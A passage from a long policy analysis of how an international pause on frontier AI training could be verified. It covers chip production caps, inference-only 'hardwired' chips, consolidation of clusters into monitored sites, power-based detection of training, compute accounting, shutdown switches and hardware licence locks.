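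If chip production continues during a pause, developers could use the accumulated chips to train much larger models as soon as the pause ends, a situation known as a compute overhang. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites warnings about this from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the paper's own mathematical model, the effect of a pause depends on when it starts. In one scenario with growing compute, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to accumulated risk during the pause and reduces it by 0.201 afterwards, but a pause that starts later than about month 13 increases the total. The benefit of the early pause assumes that risk rises in proportion to the speed of development, and faster catching up could be more dangerous than that. A cap on chip production would reduce this danger because developers would have fewer chips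 when training resumed.

Two of the eight proposals (Al Ramiah et al. and Scher et al.) include production caps. The effect of a cap depends heavily on whether it limits the number of chips or their computing power. If a cap allowed five million chips a year and each generation were twice as fast as the last, the yearly addition to the world's computing power would double with each generation. A cap in H100-equivalents would avoid this. Factories could then replace worn-out chips with fewer, faster ones while total computing power stayed constant.

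Limits on new data centres are easier to explain to voters and to check from outside. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a bill that would ban building more AI computing power in the United States, as well as related exports, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*. They say it would stop a global race. The article objects that the bill is unilateral disarmament and would let other countries overtake American companies while hackers are already attacking American systems. The export ban would partly address this, since American companies design most advanced AI chips, but China could keep building with its own. The objection would be much weaker against a treaty that imposed the same limits on China.

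The bill's effect would also depend on how it defined additional computing power. A ban on new buildings alone would let companies fill their existing ones with faster chips. David Krueger, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal who founded the campaign group Evitable, wrote after the November 2026 elections that stopping AI requires targeting the chips (Krueger 2026, *The midterms weren't really about data centers*).

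A complete halt would be the simplest rule to check, because any new AI chip would be a violation. The post *we need a hardware moratorium now*, on the forum LessWrong, calls for one, arguing that chip factories are harder to hide than data centres. It proposes stopping the production and sale of chips destined for training clusters, and enforcing this through controls on EUV machines and agreements with factories. The post acknowledges that this would do serious harm to scientific computing, weather modelling and medical imaging, which use the same chips. Limiting the ban to chips for training clusters would spare these users only if somebody checked how each buyer used its chips, and the rule would then lose much of its simplicity.

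Koopmanschap and Barten treat halting chip production as a last resort if tracking fails. A halt would not affect the 20 million chips already in use, which could be used to train AI models for as long as they lasted.

### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper on what they call a "hardwired pause". They propose that factories switch to chips that can run existing models but are impractical for training new ones. Three of the researchers have explained the plan to a general audience: Fithian, the philosopher Wesley Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen, all at Berkeley. It has four parts:

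- Factories stop making AI chips that can train frontier models.
- They make inference-only chips instead, so that the supply of AI services can keep growing.
- Owners retire their old chips as the new ones become available. Until then, inspectors check that nobody uses the old ones for frontier training.
- Internationally governed "scientific preserves" keep some training-capable chips for research that is declared in advance and open to scrutiny.

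The plan would make production records much more informative. If a site contained only chips that couldn't train AI models, inspectors would no longer need to know what each chip was doing. They would instead have to confirm that the factory had made the approved design, for example by examining the circuits of randomly selected finished chips.

Limiting data centres to inference-only chips would also lengthen breakout time. A government that expelled inspectors from a data centre full of ordinary chips could start training the same day. If the centre held only inference chips, the government would first have to restart production of ordinary chips, which would take a long time and be visible to others.

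#### What the chips would lack

In training, after the model makes a prediction, the chip works backwards to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error, then stores the corrected weights. Inference needs only the prediction step. Holliday told Nautilus that an inference-only chip would restrict operations that training requires, and that manufacturers could make it run only models that had passed a safety test.

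The most restrictive design builds one model's weights into the chip's circuits, so that nobody can change them afterwards. AI Central's article *Hardwired* describes an existing chip of this kind, the HC1, made by the Toronto start-up Taalas. It contains Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta. Taalas claims that the chip produces about 17,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per second for each user, 74 times as many as an Nvidia H200. Nobody had published independent tests when the article appeared. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025), by engineers at Chinese research institutes and the chip company Cambricon, proposes another design of this kind.

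The HC1 needs neither high-bandwidth memory nor advanced packaging, so governments could stop the supply of both for AI chips without affecting this design. That could make a treaty easier to enforce. But the chip is far from a frontier product. It holds eight billion weights on 815 square millimetres of silicon, slightly more than an H100's processor uses. At the same density, a model with a trillion weights would need 125 chips, enough to fill about 13 of the servers that AI Central describes. A factory would also need a new design for each model.

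ETN's *Raudalle poltettu LLM on äärimmäisen nopea*, an article in the Finnish electronics press, argues that these chips are too rigid for cloud services and general-purpose AI. Owners cannot correct, fine-tune or replace the model without buying a new chip. As Eichengreen and colleagues argue, a pause would remove much of this disadvantage because a model would no longer be out of date within months. A pause would not help if someone found a way around the model's safeguards. The owner could put a separate filter in front of the model but could not retrain the model itself.

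The HC1 is slightly more flexible than this suggests, because it has ordinary memory for LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that modify a model's behaviour. The owner could train an adapter on other hardware and load it onto the chip. Adapters are a form of post-training, so treaty drafters would have to decide whether to allow them.

A less rigid design would run any model but have too little arithmetic power to train one efficiently. Yuan and Long (2026), in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*, explain that generating text requires a lot of memory but little calculation, so the arithmetic units of an ordinary AI chip work at only a few percent of their capacity. A chip with fewer of these units could therefore generate text cheaply but would be slow at training.

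But a model also has to read the user's prompt, which takes intensive calculation, much as training does. Amazon designed its Trainium chip for training and found that it excels at reading prompts, according to Techzine's *Cerebras partnership breathes new life into AWS Trainium*. AI Central's *Tools For The Job* reports that Nvidia, AMD and Amazon now all pair one kind of chip for reading with another for writing. The reading chips are ordinary AI chips or, in Amazon's case, training chips. If a treaty banned them, users would have to accept slower processing of long documents, or chip designers would have to find another way to make the reading chips useless for training.

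A chip that runs inference quickly may also be able to train models. Cerebras chips, for example, are among the fastest at generating text and can also be used for training. The engineers and journalists who describe these products were not assessing the hardwired pause. Their evidence suggests that model-specific chips are a workable way to prevent training, at least for small models, but it is much less clear how to build a flexible chip that cannot train.

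#### The transition

Fithian says that producing the new chips would take time, but neither the interview nor the essay includes a schedule. Manufacturers would have to design chips for the approved models, produce them in quantity and install them. If factories stopped making the old kind on the first day, there would be no new AI chips until the replacements arrived. Prices for existing chips would rise, making smuggling more profitable and increasing the pressure on governments to grant exceptions.

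Retiring the old chips would also be expensive. At $30,000 each, roughly the price of an H100 in mid-2025, 20.2 million chips would cost about $600 billion. Many are old enough to be worth far less, but their owners would probably still demand compensation or a long transition. Until the old chips were gone, the plan would depend on the same monitoring as any other pause, and Fithian acknowledges that the monitoring tools are still in development. The scientific preserves would need monitoring permanently.

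#### Whether it could last a decade

Eichengreen and colleagues write that a pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how fast training becomes more efficient. They concede that inspectors might never detect someone training a small model on a single computer. But they argue that training a model well beyond the present frontier would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and that the evader would have to persuade the world that all these chips were doing something else. Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips over four to six months.

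The argument is strong at the start of a pause but weakens as algorithms improve. Suppose a dangerous model would take ten times as much computing as Astra, which means a million of the same chips running for the same four to six months. The table shows how many chips the project would need later.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Chips needed after 5 years | Chips needed after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
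| 3× | 4,100 | 17 |
| 1.5× | 130,000 | 17,000 |
| 1.12× | 580,000 | 330,000 |

The first row uses the lowest published estimate of recent algorithmic progress that Barnett cites. At that pace, a few racks of old chips would be enough well before the decade ended. The last row assumes a tenth of that pace, and the evader would still need a very large data centre after ten years. The claim of a decade therefore depends on a large slowdown in algorithmic progress. The pause itself would cause some of that slowdown, and a research ban would make a decade more plausible.

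Capabilities could also improve through heavier use of inference, which the new chips would make cheaper. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists repeated attempts at a problem and systems of agents among the ways a weaker model can reach frontier performance. Holliday says inference-only chips would prevent an AI system from improving itself by training a successor, which is true if no other chips are available. The system could still look for better algorithms, and someone with hidden chips could use those algorithms.

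#### Whether states would keep to it

Fithian and Holliday assume that the United States and China both want to pause if each can verify that the other has paused. Fithian thinks that if either refused, supply chain controls could slow it down a lot, but imposing a pause on a superpower would be much harder. Holliday thinks political willingness may be the hardest part of the plan. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote on 30 November that a pause was "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei argued that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first and that companies can build it safely. Lifland replied that making AI very safe would take many years of slower development, and that the American lead over China is too short to allow this without an international agreement.

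Eichengreen and colleagues also warn that countries might abandon the pause if the initial census of chips were incomplete. They add that the developers of the approved models could become monopolists, since nobody could train a competitor, and governments would have to regulate their prices. Model-specific chips would make this problem worse, because customers could not switch to another company's model without replacing their hardware.

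Their main reason for expecting cooperation to last comes from game theory. The two governments would face the same choice repeatedly, so a government tempted to cheat would have to weigh the immediate gain against the losses once the agreement collapsed. This deters cheating only if the other side can still retaliate after discovering the violation. *Agreements Have a Clock* argues that any such agreement can last only while each country has time to answer a secret advance by the other. If a few months' lead in AI were enough to win permanently, the threat of future losses would deter nobody. The hardwired pause would lengthen the time available to respond by removing chips that can train AI models, provided neither side had kept a large hidden stock.

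## Gathering chips into monitored sites and checking what they do

After locating a cluster, inspectors still have to find out whether anyone is using it for forbidden training. Most plans would make this easier through consolidation, which means moving chips into a small number of declared, monitored data centres. Article V of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues describes consolidation in detail.

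### What has to move

Article V applies to every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. Each government must find the clusters on its territory and ensure they are in facilities it has declared to the treaty's technical agency. The chips still belong to their owners. A data centre with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could usually stay where it is once it had monitoring equipment and better physical security. Owners of clusters below 1,000 would have to send their chips to a larger site and use them remotely, much as cloud customers already do. Clusters between these sizes would move only if nobody could secure or monitor their building.

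Governments could buy chips or offer incentives such as cheap electricity. If an American owner refused, the government could use eminent domain, its power to take private property for public use in exchange for compensation.

The draft's two timetables for consolidating clusters don't match. Article V gives states 120 days to consolidate every cluster, but the search plan in the appendix allows two years for those between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents. A state that followed the appendix could be in breach of Article V for about 20 months.

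Owners and governments could also divert chips during a move, so the draft includes safeguards. Foreign inspectors may accompany the domestic authorities, compare deliveries with inventories, and ask for chain-of-custody records, which show who held the chips at each stage. A government must give 14 days' notice of any planned transfer, and the agency must approve it. Owners may not split a cluster into smaller groups to escape the rule or rotate chips among sites to confuse inspectors. Broken chips count as working chips until the agency certifies their destruction, because someone might repair them.

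### The size of the task

Epoch AI counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips, which is about 2.5 million servers at eight chips each. By monitoring the 96 sites in its survey, inspectors could cover an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. The remaining chips would fill about 1,100 more sites at 10,000 chips per site, or about 11,000 at 1,000 per site.

Keeping one American and one Chinese inspector on duty at all hours takes about ten people per site, allowing for shifts and holidays. A hundred sites would need 1,000 inspectors, while 11,000 sites would need 110,000. This is the main practical reason for wanting few sites. Under Article V, the agency can require a state with too many sites to consolidate further. The sites should also be easy to reach, for example within 12 hours of an airport with scheduled international flights.

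Nobody knows how many chips would have to move. If 5 percent of the world's stock were in clusters too small to stay where they are, governments would have to move about a million chips. To finish in 120 days, they would need to move more than 1,000 servers a day. At roughly one kilowatt per chip, the receiving sites would need a gigawatt of spare capacity, slightly more than the capacity of xAI's Colossus 2. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that states might have to build more capacity first. Since that usually takes at least 18 months, many owners would probably have to leave their chips switched off in storage for a year or more.

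### Inspections at short notice

Consolidation covers only declared clusters, so Article X also provides for challenge inspections, modelled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Any member state with credible information about a suspected site can request one. If the United States and China both approve, the host government has 24 hours to grant access. In the meantime, other states may watch the site, and their officials may search people and vehicles leaving it.

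In a day, an operator could erase a hard disk but probably couldn't remove the cooling and electrical equipment of a large cluster. Sixteen H100s are harder to catch because they fit into two servers, and inspectors would have to arrive before those were driven away.

The larger weakness is political, because the United States and China can each block an inspection on their own territory. The inspected state also has to approve the inspectors, and no state has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a treaty could partially remedy this by treating refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. The other side would then know that something was wrong, but not what was in the building.

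### Accounting for chip time

At a declared site, inspectors don't need to know everything the chips have done. They need to know that too little unexplained chip time remains for a forbidden training run. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call this compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of the work on the chips, and inspectors confirm enough of it to rule out a violation. The share of chip time that a violator would need to hide is:

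share = FLOP in the forbidden run ÷ FLOP the site can perform in the period

At 50 percent utilisation, a site with 10,000 H100s can perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. A training run at the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would use 0.6 percent of that, or 0.06 percent of the yearly capacity of a site with 100,000 H100s. To rule out such a run at the larger site, inspectors would have to account for more than 99.9 percent of its work.

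Monitoring is much easier with a higher threshold. The operator of the larger site would have to hide 63 percent of the site's capacity to exceed 10²⁷ FLOP within a year, and the smaller site could not reach that total in that time even at full capacity.

The table compares ways to account for a site's chips and their work.

| Method | What it can show | What it exposes | Use with existing chips |
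|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | that the declared chips are present | the site's size and equipment | yes |
| Resident inspectors | changes to equipment and cabling | whatever the inspectors can see or hear | yes |
| Cameras and seals | whether anyone has moved or opened a server | the layout and staff movements | yes |
| Bandwidth limits | that separate groups of chips cannot easily train together | very little | yes, with modified network equipment |
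| Power sensors | whether chips are training, in early tests | possibly details of the model | yes, with sensors attached |
| Traffic records | whether declared work matches the data that passed through | little, if inspectors keep only fingerprints | yes, but the device is only a design |
| Rerunning samples | whether a declared job gave the declared result | code, data and weights, unless a trusted site protects them | yes, but the trusted site does not exist |

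### Counting, cameras and resident inspectors

The simplest methods could start soonest. Scher and Thiergart estimate that inspectors could count chips, check their serial numbers and install cameras within a year of a decision to do so. Joint control of the gates would take up to two years. Everything entering or leaving would then pass a checkpoint watched by both sides, which would make it hard to remove or replace chips.

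The cameras would point at the chips and the cables between them. Seals would show whether anyone had opened a server between visits. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities. Resident inspectors have a precedent too, since the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two at every commercial nuclear power plant.

These methods reveal almost nothing about how operators are using the chips, because a server training a model looks the same as one running a trained model. Inspectors in the building could also learn secrets. For this reason, Article VII of the draft treaty allows less physical access and more automated monitoring at sites that matter for national security. Other states might consider these exceptions unfair, and they would most want thorough inspections at military sites.

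### Limits on communication between chips

Inspectors can also make large training runs impractical without inspecting any software. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data centre into pods of, for example, 128 chips, with full-speed connections within each pod and slow connections between pods. Each pod could still answer users' questions, because text needs very little bandwidth. Training across pods would be extremely slow, because in ordinary training the chips must share their corrections to the model's weights after every step.

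For a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes per correction, one full exchange is two terabytes. It would take 23 days over a connection that carries one megabyte per second, which is enough for more than 100,000 words of text per second. Training involves many thousands of these exchanges. Developers can reduce the traffic by compressing the corrections or sharing them less often, so the limit would have to be stricter than this example suggests.

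The method works with existing chips, and cameras can show that nobody has changed the cables. Its main drawback is that the limit could also block permitted uses that need more data, such as generating video.

Pods of 128 would still be too large for the treaty that Scher and colleagues later drafted. A single pod of H100s could complete 10²⁴ FLOP in about six months and reach the 10²³ FLOP limit for post-training in 18 days, without communicating with any other pod. Pods of 16, the draft's cluster cap, would be slow enough, but the largest models might not run well on so few chips. Bandwidth limits are therefore better suited to preventing frontier runs than to enforcing a low threshold.

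### Telling training from inference by power use

In 2024, Scher and Thiergart doubted that power measurements could catch a determined cheater. They thought an operator could disguise training as inference by making it, for example, 20 percent slower, a slowdown a government could easily accept. Tests published in 2026 give some reason for more optimism.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, a newer version of the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings while the chip trained or ran one of 17 language models, or was in one of 25 other states, including sitting idle. A program trained on these recordings could distinguish training, inference and other computing with 97 percent accuracy, even for models not included in its training data.

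The program works because training has stages that inference lacks. The clearest sign of training is a brief drop in the chip's power use during the last of these stages, updating the weights, because that stage mostly moves data in and out of memory.

Gargiulo and Kulp then tried four ways of disguising training as inference and made another 680 recordings. For each disguise, they tested a detector trained on the other three. It caught at least 99 percent of the training recordings for three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88 percent for the hardest one. Adding a rule that looked for the drop in power raised this to at least 98 percent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, more than Scher and Thiergart had assumed.

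This is the best public evidence so far that an outside sensor can tell training from inference, but it comes from a single chip and models with 4 to 21 billion weights. Gargiulo and Kulp added the extra rule to deal with a disguise they had already studied, and a government would have years to look for others. Every training recording contained at least one complete weight update. In a large training run, updates may be further apart, so inspectors might need longer recordings.

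Inspectors would also have to investigate false alarms. If they recorded each of 10,000 chips once an hour, they would have 240,000 recordings a day, and a false alarm rate of only 0.1 percent would produce 240 false alarms. Combining several recordings of the same chip would reduce that number, unless the same harmless program set off the detector each time.

Other researchers have used data that operators can already collect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes programs that used network traffic, chip activity and power data to identify AI training with 95 percent accuracy in records from a computing cluster at MIT. It warns that power use alone cannot separate AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Gargiulo and Kulp were able to separate them by power alone on their one chip, probably because their probe took ten million readings a second, far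 more than ordinary power monitoring takes.

A chip's own reports of its activity are also informative. Gargiulo and Kulp cite a 2026 study by Rahman and Tajdari that used these reports and averaged 98.2 percent accuracy across twenty disguises, but only 42.6 percent on the hardest. However, the operator controls the reporting software and could replace the reports with old ones from permitted work. An external probe avoids this problem, but inspectors need physical access to install and protect it.

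An external probe could also expose confidential information, since researchers have used similar physical signals to recover the design and weights of models and even users' text. A sensor that takes fewer readings per second might reduce this risk. Gargiulo and Kulp found that their detector worked almost as well using only one in every 256 readings, or about 39,000 a second.

Researchers are only beginning to measure more than one chip at a time. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a meter outside the chips can detect synchronous training, in which many chips update a model in step, even when the operator hides it in declared inference. Training methods that coordinate chips less tightly might be harder to detect. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) addresses the stricter question of whether a chip is doing the particular job its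 operator declared. Such meters have to be close to the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that an owner can generate electricity off the grid, so the power company's readings may miss part of what a site uses.

Scher and Thiergart suggest giving inspectors temporary access to the software. The inspectors would read the code for an approved job and record its power use as a reference. After leaving, they would monitor only the power readings and investigate any change. This would expose the code once rather than continuously, but the operator would need a new reference whenever the approved work changed.

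### Records of traffic and reruns of declared work

Power sensors can show what kind of work a chip is doing. To confirm the details, inspectors need records that the operator cannot rewrite later. Much of the work on such records for AI treaties began with *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, by Yonadav Shavit (2023). In Shavit's scheme, chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory, and the developer would keep enough information to prove which training run produced those weights.

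Inspectors could then rerun part of the declared training. The procedure might work like this:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves the unfinished model, together with the code and data used since the previous save. It gives the inspectors a hash of each file. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, but doesn't reveal its contents.
2. Later, the inspectors choose a few of the intervals between saves at random.
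3. A data centre that both sides trust repeats the training for those intervals, starting from the saved models.
4. It compares the results with the next saved models and tells the inspectors only whether they match.

A match is strong evidence that the declared work took place. Inspectors could check declared inference similarly, by rerunning the same prompts through the same model. Small rounding differences between runs complicate both comparisons, so inspectors would have to agree on a tolerance or make the calculations exactly repeatable.

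Random checks can detect a small violation without covering every job. A violator who needed 0.6 percent of a site's chip time for a forbidden run might hide it behind fictitious inference jobs. If these made up 0.6 percent of the register, about 470 random checks would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. At the site with 100,000 chips, where the share is 0.06 percent, the same chance would require about 4,700 checks. Both figures assume that a fictitious job always fails the check, but someone could design code and data specifically to pass a partial rerun, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

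The trusted data centre is the hardest part to provide. It would handle the code, data and weights that companies and governments protect most carefully. Scher and Thiergart think these could become as sensitive as the locations of nuclear weapons. Each side would want proof that the other had not hidden a way to copy them anywhere in the data centre, including in the design of its chips.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would make it harder to leave work out of the register. The gateway would copy all data entering or leaving a data centre, then store a hash and the time. Inspectors would hold only the hashes until they asked about a particular period, when the operator would have to show that its declared work accounted for the recorded traffic. The paper presents a schematic design, not a tested device. Training on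 data already inside the building might produce little outside traffic, so inspectors would also need power sensors or network taps between the chips.

### Three designs and their timetables

Both Baker and colleagues and Scher and Thiergart combine many of these methods. So does *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report by Harack, Trager and colleagues. The three studies give different impressions of how soon states could check what chips are doing.

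| Study | Main approach | What is ready early | What takes longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | physical access first, technical devices later | counting and cameras, in under a year | monitoring computers beside the chips, designed and tested in under two years and then installed; equivalents inside chips, in perhaps three to five years |
| Baker and colleagues | six largely independent layers | whistleblower programmes and interviews | chip security features, network taps and power sensors, with no date |
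| Harack and colleagues | special monitoring hardware and a mutually verified data centre | no way to verify rules on data-centre computing | robust verification after a few years of serious work |

The studies disagree less than the table suggests. Harack and colleagues assume that a treaty must cover even military and intelligence uses of AI without exposing secrets, and that developers can spread training over many sites with little loss. Under those assumptions, no existing method is good enough. Scher and Thiergart also expect governments to cheat, but they would let inspectors make up for missing technology with more intrusive access. Two governments that urgently wanted a pause and accepted some risk to their secrets could have inspectors in the buildings within months.

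Baker and colleagues put more weight on redundancy. Three of their six layers are technical: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data between chips, and sensors for signals such as power. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Each layer could in principle verify compliance on its own, so a cheater would have to defeat all six. But Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until those improve substantially, so a treaty that began soon would have to rely on the three human ones.

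Their design also targets larger runs, which use thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand H100s running for three months at half speed would perform about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, eight times the amount at which Scher and colleagues would ban a run. The design may not work at that lower threshold.

All three studies rely on reviews of earlier work, technical analysis or expert judgment. Such work can show that a method is consistent with known engineering and identify the missing parts, but not how many false alarms a busy data centre would produce, whether inspectors would notice a disguise they had never seen, or how much they would learn about the operator's secrets. MIRI's 2026 summary of Scher and Thiergart's report still described indirect methods such as power measurement as hard to make robust against cheating.

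In a useful field trial, one team would spend several months hiding training runs in a working data centre fitted with sensors, a second team would try to find them, and a third would try to steal secrets through the monitoring equipment. Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes and adversarial tests of this sort. Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China test their procedures together before the full treaty begins. Until someone runs such trials, the published readiness dates are best read as estimates of when the equipment could exist, and they give little indication of when a rival government would trust it.

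### Switching chips off

Under Article VII of the draft treaty, owners must power down their chips whenever the agency decides that existing methods cannot provide enough assurance about what the chips are doing. Inspectors must continually confirm that the chips stay off. Scher and colleagues expect that some sites might have to remain off until better monitoring technology is ready.

A complete shutdown is much easier to check than permitted use. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts in operation. If the operator secretly used 1 percent of the chips, the extra 100 kilowatts would be hard to notice at a running site but obvious at one that should be using no power. Inspectors could disconnect the power cables, seal the connections and install meters and cameras. The meters would have to be at the servers, because grid readings would not show power from a hidden generator or battery.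 This method works with any chip and reveals almost nothing about its owner's software.

Shutting down chips is also expensive. Ten thousand H100s cost roughly $300 million in mid-2025. If they last five years, leaving them idle wastes about $60 million a year, not counting the building and the lost services. Scher and Thiergart consider shutdown suitable mainly for emergencies and transitions, because hospitals, companies and public agencies may come to depend on AI.

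Shutdown does little to lengthen breakout time. A government that expelled the inspectors could reconnect the power and start training within days. Removing the network equipment and storing it in another country would slow this down, although the government might have hidden spares. Either the United States or China could also veto the agency's order.

### Concentrated power and shared off-switches

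The main objection to consolidation is that it puts a powerful technology where a government can easily seize it. A ruler could take over a few monitored sites and use existing models for surveillance, propaganda or repression. The register would list the address of every site, and other countries would have that list too. Article XII of the draft explicitly allows states to seize or destroy chip clusters, as a last resort, to stop the development of superintelligence. Scher and colleagues regard this vulnerability as an advantage, because a government is less likely to cheat if others can quickly disable its chips, but a country that distrusts its rivals may see it as a reason not to join.

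Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, but argue that the present course is worse, because if a company built superintelligence that obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people could gain unrivalled power. They also point out that chips would remain privately owned after consolidation. As safeguards, they propose narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries. Baker and colleagues would limit monitoring to large-scale computing, keep as much information as possible confidential, and require several parties to approve any enforcement action.

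These replies answer some versions of the objection better than others. Much of the world's AI computing is already in about a hundred large sites, which a determined government could seize without a treaty. Consolidation would add the smaller clusters of universities, start-ups and independent groups. These clusters may be a small share of the total, but their owners are the people most likely to want computing power beyond the government's reach. The comparison with superintelligence also doesn't address fears about abuse of today's models. Private ownership is weak protection too if the government controls access to the sites.

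Off-switches held by several states could reduce the danger of seizure. In their notes on withdrawal from the treaty, Scher and colleagues suggest that American and Chinese officials could install "mutual killswitches" in the monitored clusters that would let either country permanently disable the other's chips. A government that seized a site or left the treaty would risk being left with useless hardware. Another option is to put important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate the chips if their owner's government withdrew. Scher and colleagues include neither measure in the draft treaty because they prefer to keep its deterrents to a minimum.

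A shutdown switch that one rival can use alone would be dangerous. A false alarm or an unrelated dispute could lead that country to disable services that millions of people depend on, and hackers would have good reason to attack the switch. Requiring both countries to agree would prevent either from acting alone, but the offender could then refuse. A middle course would be to divide control among, for example, five states and let any three of them act, so that no single state could trigger the switch or block it. The two rivals would still have to agree on which other three states share control.

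A shutdown switch could cut the electricity or permanently disable the chips. Cutting the electricity is reversible, which makes a mistake less harmful, but a government that controlled the building could reconnect it. Permanently disabling the chips would deter seizure better but make a false alarm far more damaging. A reversible switch that still worked after a takeover of the building would probably have to be part of the chips.

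## Locks and limits built into chips

A hardware lock is a mechanism in a chip or its firmware (the low-level software that runs a device) that limits or disables certain uses. Manufacturers can often update firmware after a sale. A lock would keep working even after a government closed a site to foreign inspectors, but that government would still have the chips and could try to break the locks.

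### Location from signal delay

Several locks depend on knowing where a chip is. No signal travels faster than light, so the time a chip takes to answer a message limits how far away it can be. A check might work like this:

1. A trusted "landmark" server sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the exchange took.

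The chip can be no further away than:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond. Suppose a data centre in Singapore buys a chip, and the chip responds to a server in the same city within 10 milliseconds. The signal has to travel there and back, so the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there or on the Chinese mainland. If the response takes 20 milliseconds, the limit is 3,000 kilometres, and the chip could be in Singapore on a slow connection or in southern China.

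A server can time a chip's reply to calculate the chip's maximum distance, since no signal travels faster than light. A smuggler cannot make a distant chip seem closer, but an honest owner needs a fast connection to prove where a chip is. Each millisecond of delay, including the time the chip spends computing its answer, adds 150 kilometres to the maximum distance. Servers in several cities can narrow the area, but the method is much better at confirming the country than the building.

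It is also cheap. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, by Samar Ansari of the University of Chester, cites an estimate by the researchers Brass and Aarne that several dozen landmark servers would be enough. Brass and Aarne put the cost of setting up and maintaining the system at under $1 million over several years.

The weak point is the secret key, because anyone who extracts it can program another device near the server to answer as the chip while the chip is elsewhere. MIRI warns that current chips are not designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting the key.

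### Licences that expire

Offline licensing limits how much work a chip can do. In the version Al Ramiah and colleagues describe, a chip that has used up its budget of FLOP stops or slows down severely until the owner loads a new licence from a national regulator or treaty agency. The licence can arrive on a storage device, so the method also works at sites without an internet connection. In a scheme from the American research institute RAND, a chip whose licence had expired would run at 1 percent of its normal speed. Intel already sells a similar product, On Demand, which activates extra features of its Xeon processors after purchase.

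An expiring licence is also a more reliable way to shut off a chip than a shutdown command. An owner can block a command by disconnecting the chip from the network, but a disconnected chip would still shut off when its licence expired.

According to Ansari, the most detailed design is by the researcher James Petrie. It would spread thousands of small security blocks across a chip, each controlling a circuit that the chip needs. Without a valid licence, the blocks would shut off these circuits and the chip would stop working properly. Each block takes about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors may be too few once each block includes protection against physical attacks.

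How long a licence should last depends on the treaty's threshold. Suppose a government renews the licences for 100,000 H100s and expels the inspectors the next day. If the licences last 30 days and the chips run at half speed, they can still perform almost:

100,000 × 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 2.6 × 10⁶ s = 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This is about a quarter of the compute used in a recent frontier run, so monthly licences could stop such a run before it finished. But it is 130 times the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Enforcing that limit at a site of this size would require licences that expire about every five hours. Renewals that frequent would need a network connection, and an outage of a few hours could shut down the whole site. At a site with 1,000 chips, licences could last three weeks.

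A licence also limits all of a chip's work equally, so an agency that wanted to stop training at a site would have to stop inference there too, unless the chip could distinguish between the two.

### Limits on total computing and speed

To enforce a cap on FLOP, a chip has to count its own operations. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and traffic between chips. But engineers designed them to find faults, and someone who controlled the firmware could probably falsify the counts.

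An accurate count of a chip's operations would still not show which work was forbidden. A simple cap that kept 1,000 chips below 10²⁴ FLOP in total would allow each chip 10²¹ FLOP. An H100 running at half speed would reach that limit in 23 days, even if it were used only to answer questions.

Petrie and colleagues would attach the count to the model instead. As Al Ramiah and colleagues explain, a secure processor beside each chip would issue a "receipt" with every intermediate result, recording how much computing went into it. Anyone checking the finished weights could add up the receipts, including those from other chips. The receipts would provide much of the history that Aguirre's way of counting requires. They could also expose a developer who split a large run into small ones, if every chip involved had such a processor.

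A lock could also limit a chip's speed. A forbidden training run would then take longer, but a violator could make up for it by using more chips.

### Limits on bandwidth between chips

Bandwidth limits slow training far more than inference. Inspectors could impose them by changing a data centre's cables, but a limit inside the chip would be harder to remove. According to Ansari, the US Commerce Department has asked for comments on one such rule, under which chips could communicate freely within an authorised pod, but at less than one gigabyte per second with any chip outside it.

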